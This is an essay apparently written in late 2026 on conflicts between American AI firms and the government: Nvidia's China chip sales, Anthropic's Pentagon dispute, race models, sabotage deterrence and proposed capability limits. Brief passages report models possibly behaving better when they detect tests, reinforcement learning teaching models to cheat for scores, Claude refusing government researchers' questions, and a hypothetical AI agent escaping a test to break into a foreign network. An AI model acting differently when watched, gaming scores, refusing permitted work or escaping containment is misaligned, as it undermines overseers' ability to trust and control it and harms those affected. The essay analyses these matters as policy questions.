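Faster permits for power stations would help both American AI companies and the government, but their interests can conflict elsewhere. A company's strength adds to the country's only if the company sells to the state, keeps its technology from rivals and accepts some costs that its customers won't cover. In 2026 two leading American companies publicly clashed with parts of the government, Nvidia over chips that reached China and Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its models. Companies may also do less to prevent theft than the country needs, though this has caused less conflict.

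### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that these sales also help the United States. He explained why at a Washington event in December 2025, recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). If American companies give up the Chinese market, he said, Chinese companies will build their own chips and software to fill it, then export them. He thinks this happened with 5G mobile networks, when Huawei grew large in a protected home market and then sold its equipment abroad. He also argues that Chinese customers who can buy American chips will come to depend on them, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

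The 5G comparison is weakened by a change in Huawei's chip supply. Huawei could order advanced chips from Taiwan's TSMC when it was building 5G equipment, but it now struggles to get enough AI chips made. An Nvidia chip sold in China therefore probably adds to China's computing power more often than it takes a sale from Huawei. Huang also said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the West's grew by 20 to 30 per cent. But the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a Chinese industry that only doubled its output of computing power would fall behind.

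Beijing is also trying to avoid depending on American chips. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes selling chips to China at all, but he too has a commercial interest, because his company competes with the Chinese labs that would use them.

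Selling licensed chips to China earns Nvidia a lot of money and reduces the American lead only modestly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in one quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. A year of sales at that rate would bring Nvidia almost $10 billion and add about 11 per cent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were using in early 2026. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, the extra chips would shorten China's seven-month lag by about half a month. Selling Nvidia's newest chips without limits would reduce the lead far more.

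#### Lobbying and smuggling

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, one of the principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). A year earlier, he had lobbied members of the same committee to remove a provision from a bill (The National, 2025). The main proposal at the time, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia said its sales abroad never left American customers short and that the law would solve a problem that didn't exist. Congress dropped the proposal from that year's defence act.

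Huang also says the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. According to the chairmen's summary in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he would even sell chips to a company involved in genocide if the sale were legal. Leaving such decisions to the law is reasonable only if the law reflects the public interest, and Nvidia works hard to influence the law. The company gave $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom about a month before the administration allowed H200 sales. Huang testified that the two were unrelated, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026), and nobody has shown otherwise.

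Smuggling creates a simpler conflict of interest, because Nvidia earns the same amount from a chip whether the buyer keeps it in Malaysia or secretly sends it to China. Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, but Nvidia could truthfully say this without having checked its customers closely. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard from Nvidia's top lawyer and then said the company's controls were probably those of a video-game chip maker.

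The hearings followed reports of a relationship between Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, which is under investigation for smuggling and denies wrongdoing. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Jensen Huang testified that he gave her no confidential information and did not think she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after the White House intervened, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). While he was away, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without explaining why. It has since begun requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips, and has set up a board committee on national security. Nvidia could have taken these steps years earlier but had little commercial reason to.

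### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was willing to sell to the government, but only with limits on how its models could be used. The American military was already using Claude on classified systems when Defense Secretary Hegseth, in his AI strategy of January 2026, told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, both of which the law might allow. In February, the company refused Hegseth's request to remove these limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

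The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could conduct. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without human involvement, and that AI could turn scattered, legally available data into surveillance on a scale lawmakers had never considered. The Pentagon had a point, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over Anthropic's terms. Anthropic did too, because a developer may know better than its customer when a model is likely to fail.

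On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, when he could have bought from another company instead. The designation barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and allowed the department to stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for it. He had also threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

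Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the one made under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that one covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that the government didn't have to prove hostile intent.

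The government told the appeals court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was installed. The majority still found the risk real because Anthropic's training could limit what the model would do. It also found that Hegseth had skipped legally required procedures, but called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic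 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The two courts also disagreed about motive. The California judge thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements on AI policy, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the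 government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can keep excluding its products.

The exclusion hurts both sides. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, although it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a listing. The Pentagon has given up a supplier whose models are often the best available, but it can still buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Having several leading developers protects the government from any one supplier's refusal, which makes the blacklisting harder to justify. The ruling may also let officials use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

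### Who pays for security

Stolen model weights would hurt the developer, but they could hurt the rest of the country much more. Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion in lost business and cost everyone else in the country $9 billion, through a weaker military position and more cyberattacks. Suppose also that a security programme costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of a theft from 20 to 10 per cent. On average, the programme would save the company $100 million a year, so the company would lose money by paying for it, but it would save the country as a whole $1 billion a year, more than three times the programme's cost.

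These numbers are invented, and companies have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property. But a Chinese lab that stole a model might use it only inside China, where American developers sell little, so the developer might lose few customers. Tight security also slows research. A lab that makes its engineers work on isolated computers may fall behind an American competitor that doesn't, even if requiring this of both labs would make the country safer.

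Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, add that companies probably protect their algorithmic secrets much less well than the government protected the secrets of the atomic and space ages. Both men worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. They think companies should remain mainly responsible for their own defences, but that the government should warn them about foreign hacking attempts and help them vet foreign staff. The RAND team that studied the theft of model weights in 2024 defined five levels of security. It judged that the highest, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not yet achievable and would need government help.

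### Do engineers owe the state their help?

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, two executives at the military software company Palantir, argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that engineers have a duty to help defend the country. Their summary of the book, which Palantir published as *The Technological Republic, in brief*, begins with the claim that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible. They argue that military power will increasingly depend on software and that America's adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide. In their view, citizens can debate whether a war is right, but engineers should still give soldiers the best tools they can, just as they would build a marine a better rifle.

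AI engineers owe the country something in one sense, since public money paid for much of the research behind modern AI. But that doesn't oblige them to build weapons. They also pay taxes, and a person can owe something to a country without having to obey whichever government is in office. An engineer who refuses to supply an unreliable weapon may serve the country better than one who agrees.

Karp and Zamiska also have an obvious interest in the argument. Palantir built the Maven targeting system, and it gains when the Pentagon buys more software and when other companies' engineers feel they should help supply it. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Palantir chose military work when many technology companies avoided it. But the duty is profitable for Palantir, while it would cost Nvidia money if it also meant giving up legal sales to China. None of the 22 points in the summary mentions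 giving up such sales.

In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of employees protested. Other companies took over the work, and Maven is now the Pentagon's most widely used AI system for operations. The episode suggests that one company's refusal does little lasting harm when others can do the work. It also made the Pentagon explain publicly what it wanted AI for. But if every capable company refused, the armed forces would have a serious problem, and Karp and Zamiska's case would be much stronger.

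### Four remedies

The US government could try to make companies' AI work serve national interests by paying them, bargaining with them, regulating them or taking over the work. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Conflict it handles best | Cost in freedom | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and procurement reform | Terms of military use | Low, if companies can refuse | Low after the reforms |
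| Buchanan and Collins's bargain | Help with security and military adoption | Low to moderate | Probably a gain |
| Mandatory rules | Chip sales and security against theft | Moderate | Depends on the rules |
| State-led project | All three, in principle | High | High at first, then uncertain |

#### Contracts and procurement reform

A contract can settle many disputes before they become emergencies. It can list prohibited uses, require a long notice period before a supplier withdraws, and let the government run the model on its own computers. The Pentagon could also build important systems so that it can swap one company's model for another's. Keeping two suppliers ready costs more than relying on one, but it lets either one refuse. Simpler purchasing rules would also help, because many commercial companies find selling to the Pentagon too much trouble.

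Government contracts have limited influence over the largest AI companies because these companies don't need the money much. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic raised about 400 times that amount in its share listing. Contracts also can't stop Nvidia from selling chips to other buyers unless the government is prepared to buy them itself.

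#### The grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins think the government has more valuable things to offer than money. They propose a bargain in which it would help companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies. They cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, and a study that found 70 per cent of top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, explain the technology to officials and let the government test their models for dangerous abilities. The article discloses that Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic.

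This arrangement has been compared to the American railways of the 1800s, which private companies built under public laws and safety standards. The arrangement would take little freedom from companies and could speed up construction and military adoption. But most of what the government would provide, such as a larger electricity grid, would also help companies that refused the Pentagon's terms.

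The bargain also needs trust. Buchanan and Collins wrote that limits on surveillance and other abuses were essential to winning the confidence of AI developers. Within months of the article's publication, Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over such limits. Buchanan and Collins expected constant renegotiation but gave no procedure for deciding who prevails in such a dispute. Closer ties could also give companies more influence over the officials who are supposed to restrain them, and Nvidia's access to the White House shows the danger.

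#### Mandatory rules

Rules work best where a company would lose by acting alone. If the government required every leading lab to meet the same security standard, no American lab would fall behind another by complying. Export controls already work this way for chips, since they stop Nvidia's American competitors from taking the sales Nvidia gives up. John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the chairmen who released Huang's testimony, want Congress to pass stronger controls before the end of 2026.

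Security rules could slow American labs relative to Chinese ones. Suppose a rule cut the annual chance of a model being stolen from 20 to 10 per cent, and a theft would wipe out the whole seven-month lead. The rule would then save an average of 0.7 months of lead a year, or about three weeks. If it also delayed American labs by more than three weeks a year, it would shrink the lead overall. It might still be worthwhile, because a stolen model could also help criminals or terrorists.

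It is much harder to justify a rule that forces a company to accept military uses it considers dangerous. Congress could instead decide which uses to allow. If it banned mass surveillance with AI and set conditions for autonomous weapons, neither Anthropic nor Hegseth would have to settle the matter through a contract. Congress legislates slowly, but it has more democratic authority than either of them.

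#### A state-led project

The most drastic remedy is for the government to lead the development of advanced AI itself. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading labs would join more or less voluntarily. He argued that start-ups could not keep the secrets of superintelligence safe and should not control something so powerful. In principle, a state project would sell nothing to China, do what the armed forces asked and pay for security that a private company would not.

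A single government project would also be expensive. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money, and American companies are spending at least twenty times that on AI infrastructure in 2026. Congress would have to match that spending or take control of private data centres, and moving researchers and chips into secure sites could delay work for months. A single project would also try fewer approaches than several competing labs. It might not stay secret either, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

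The greatest harm would be to freedom. If the government controlled the best models, no independent developer could refuse to let officials use them for a particular purpose, and courts and voters might not find out how they were being used. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote, opposes a Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that rivals would sabotage it. Buchanan and Collins also reject strict state control. The federal government's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is more limited: it gives scientists AI tools, computing power and government data, and leaves the development of frontier models to companies.

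### China's military-civil fusion

China's government tries to prevent these conflicts by expecting companies to serve the state from the start. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, officials encourage civilian companies and universities to share technology, staff and equipment with the armed forces. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would find it very hard to challenge the military in court, and even harder to win.

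Buchanan and Collins think military-civil fusion has given Beijing an edge. They note that the Pentagon considers Tencent central to the strategy, and say that the Chinese government has helped its technology companies with security and given them industrial secrets stolen from American businesses. Tencent denies being a military company. Georgetown's study of AI contracts found many private companies among the Chinese military's suppliers, which supports part of their case.

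Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 paper for CNAS that American officials often mistook the aims of China's military-civil fusion for achievements. State-owned arms makers had protected their business, and secrecy rules and bureaucracy had made it hard for private companies to enter the market. Chinese companies have since won more military work, but Chinese officers still complain about poor data and unreliable systems. On the public evidence, fusion has given China's military more suppliers to choose from but has not clearly put it ahead of the Pentagon in using AI.

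Chinese companies also lose business abroad because of fusion. Washington has restricted exports to many of them, including Z.ai, because of alleged military links, and foreign customers worry that Beijing could demand their data. The United States could create a milder version of this problem for its own companies. A European bank or ministry would have more reason to avoid American AI if it thought the supplier could be forced to do whatever Washington wanted.

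## Whether racing for a lead makes the leader less safe

Stricter security, independent testing and limits on military use would each slow American labs somewhat. Officials who worry about China tend to see that delay as a loss. Their critics reply that haste is itself dangerous, because a developer afraid of coming second will skip precautions. The best-known model of an AI race supports part of each argument.

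### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

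A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility toward the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

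*s* = μ / (*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams and more hostility both reduce safety. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the model's formulas when μ is 1, the value at which the full range of skill matters as much as the full range of precautions.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
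| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or *e* in the real world. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If skill matters nearly four times as much as precautions and *e* is 0.5, five teams that know only their own capability are slightly safer than two, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

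### Two countries with several labs each

Some of the model's assumptions fit the United States and China better than others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every competitor in the model gets zero after a disaster, which assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. That fits an AI that escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic, but not a faulty AI system that damages only the leader's own power grid or army.

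In the model, the race also ends for good once someone wins. That would make sense if the first very powerful AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, but such an advantage is doubtful between nuclear powers. So far, rivals have matched each new AI model within months.

Safety and speed don't always conflict either. In Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, its large Fable 5.2 model scored 2.67 and its small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. But larger models are also better at detecting tests, so part of the difference may come from Fable 5.2 behaving better when it detects one.

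The assumption about the number of teams is the hardest to apply, because governments talk about a race between two countries, but companies decide how much testing to do. In an essay quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs from one another, while Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most. An American lab's closest competitor is therefore usually another American lab, and every American lab can feel unable to accept a six-week delay even when the country is six months ahead of China.

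### The lead as a safety margin

The case for a lead comes out of the same model. When everyone knows everyone's capability, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that would be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. The most safety the leader can afford is

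*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility would raise that level to 0.4. A policy that doubles both the lead and the rival's hostility leaves the leader no safer, and export controls may well increase both to some degree.

A lead gives the leader time. If China keeps advancing at its present pace, a six-month American lead allows at most six months of delay. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 to work on safety and security. An 11-day pause by every American lab would have used about 6 per cent of the lead. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build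 the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research.

| Delay | Share of a six-month lead over China | Share of a two-month lead over another American lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, 11 days | 6% | 18% |
| Anthropic's delay, six weeks | 23% | 69% |
| Proposed waiting period, 60 to 90 days | up to 33–49% | up to all of it |

The figures in the last row are upper limits, since research could continue during the waiting period. But labs would have to wait again with each new generation, so the loss would recur.

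The second column shows why a short pause can hurt a company while doing the country little harm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A law that delayed every American lab equally would remove most of that disadvantage.

An American slowdown would probably also slow China. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If American labs held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the true gap might not shrink at all. Restricting American labs' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

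Gan's model of catching up, with the figures used earlier, gives a similar result for a complete halt. Chinese labs would close the gap at almost their normal speed at first, then more slowly as they ran out of things to copy. The United States would still be almost two months ahead after six months, and its lead would disappear after about ten. These results depend heavily on the estimate that Chinese labs could manage only about a third of the American pace on their own.

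A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use some of it to slow down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Anthropic tries to lead so that competitors will copy its safety practices, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying at the front also encourages them to go faster. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will give up days or weeks of their lead for safety, but they are poor evidence that a company would give up months.

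### Would a rival race anyway?

Many people who favour racing think the United States has no choice, because China will race whatever Americans do. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would be better off if both held back, but each gains by racing whether or not the other does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that countries could race to build AI as if there were no danger, even when the danger is great. In the extreme case where a disaster is equally likely and equally harmful whoever builds the AI, a country can't protect itself by coming second. But the danger does give countries a reason to hold back if racing makes the disaster more likely, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

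*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing increases several risks, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the United States could win a race to superintelligence and still lose its security or its democracy. People want to win because they think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if that's true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack first. A system powerful enough to defeat every other army may also be too powerful for its developers to control. And if they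 do control it, whoever gives the orders could escape the courts and voters who are supposed to restrain them.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone 8, a race between both 3, and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 60 per cent. With these numbers, a country that sees only a 50 per cent chance of its rival holding back should race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

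The argument is strongest against people such as Aschenbrenner, who expect superintelligence to arrive soon and be decisive. It is much weaker against someone who wants a modest lead in hacking or logistics. It also holds only if both governments take the danger seriously. If China's leaders think loss of control is a fantasy, they have no reason to value restraint more than winning.

### Deterrence by sabotage

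Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect fear of attack to deter states from making an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, even if the states don't trust each other. Rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI powers. The paper also recommends that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and go on strengthening their economies and armed forces.

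Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission that warned Americans about losing their lead, later warned against trying to win outright. The two positions are compatible if a country can stay ahead without its rival suspecting a bid for supremacy, but that may be hard to do.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that the plan's main weakness is how hard it is for rivals to observe each other's progress. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas an algorithmic breakthrough may happen on a few computers in an ordinary office. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a country makes a bid for dominance. Its rival's spies notice 80 per cent of real bids, but in 10 per cent of other years they mistake normal research for one. Over a century, they would raise about four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be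 attacking a country that was doing normal research.

Nobody has defined how far a state can go in AI before a rival should sabotage its work. AI takes over AI research gradually, so a rival might wait too long or strike too early. Sabotage also does less lasting damage than a nuclear weapon, because a ruined training run can restart from a saved copy and the researchers keep their knowledge. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in 2025 that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that the threat is meant to prevent.

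Supporters of deterrence can fairly reply that it doesn't need certainty. The largest data centres are impossible to hide and very expensive to lose, so even a moderate risk of losing one might make a government more careful. But the threat works only while the leader's defences are weaker than the follower's attacks. A large lead in cyber security could remove that threat, which gives a nervous follower a reason to act before that happens.

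### The September summit and what followed

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI more than to restrain it. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi decided to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that the two governments had last held such talks in May 2024 and called the gap remarkable, given the growing number of incidents.

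The White House fact sheet on the September summit describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The name avoids the word "artificial", which Trump dislikes because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. China's foreign ministry confirmed both and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry also said the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

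The announcement left out most of what an incident channel needs to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the announcement gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump opposed some sharing, saying that China wanted to stop American progress and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

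Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding he announced afterwards, on human involvement in military decisions, did not appear in any written statement. It would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds is technically taking part in the decision.

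None of this slows either country's AI development, but an incident channel could still prevent a disaster. For example, if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might take the accident for an attack unless it got a quick explanation.

### Limits that labs could agree on

The leading labs have gone further than the governments, at least in their proposals. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI better, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

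Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea in their essay of 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and said these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also complained that OpenAI had to make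 safety decisions without knowing whether other labs were following similar standards. This resembles the problem Armstrong and colleagues described, because caution puts a team at less of a disadvantage if its rivals are equally cautious.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, because AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. It is measured after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows can make the model far more capable without changing that figure.

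IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's older models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat for a higher score. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their figures aren't easy to compare.

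Kaplan prefers to combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. OpenAI had proposed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations", so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kaplan's table is still a strong argument against making perplexity the main evaluation.

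### Could the limits bind China?

Altman and Brockman want every frontier lab to accept limits, but they don't explain how to get Chinese labs to agree. If American labs reach a limit first and stop, Chinese labs will reach it about six months later, or somewhat later if they have less to copy. From then on, the limit protects the United States only if Chinese labs stop too.

Washington could use access to chips as leverage over rival states. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might develop the technology first. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is more secure than Amodei does. ChinaTalk also argues that the United States could regulate its own labs without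 a deal with rival states. That argument is persuasive for delays of weeks or a few months, but it doesn't address a limit that might have to last for years.

A formal agreement looks unlikely for now. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Beijing would probably refuse limits that froze the American lead, and Washington would refuse limits that gave China time to catch up before they took effect.

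Even willing governments would need a way to check compliance. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain size. It suggested that tracking computing power and electricity could make this practical. But Kaplan disclosed that most Claude training runs are modest in size, which makes such tracking much harder. Even a run of 10^26 operations, using about 32,000 H100s, would draw only some 45 megawatts, about 0.14 per cent of China's data-centre capacity. The high and low estimates of China's total computing power differ by 3 million H100-equivalents, enough to hide more than 90 such runs at once.

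Inspectors inside the labs would learn more than satellites could. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let several outside organisations see what its own risk staff see. But in the first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the American evaluation group METR said that it could publish its main conclusions, though Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic would have far more reason to hide such details from a Chinese inspector, and DeepSeek would have the same worry about an American one.

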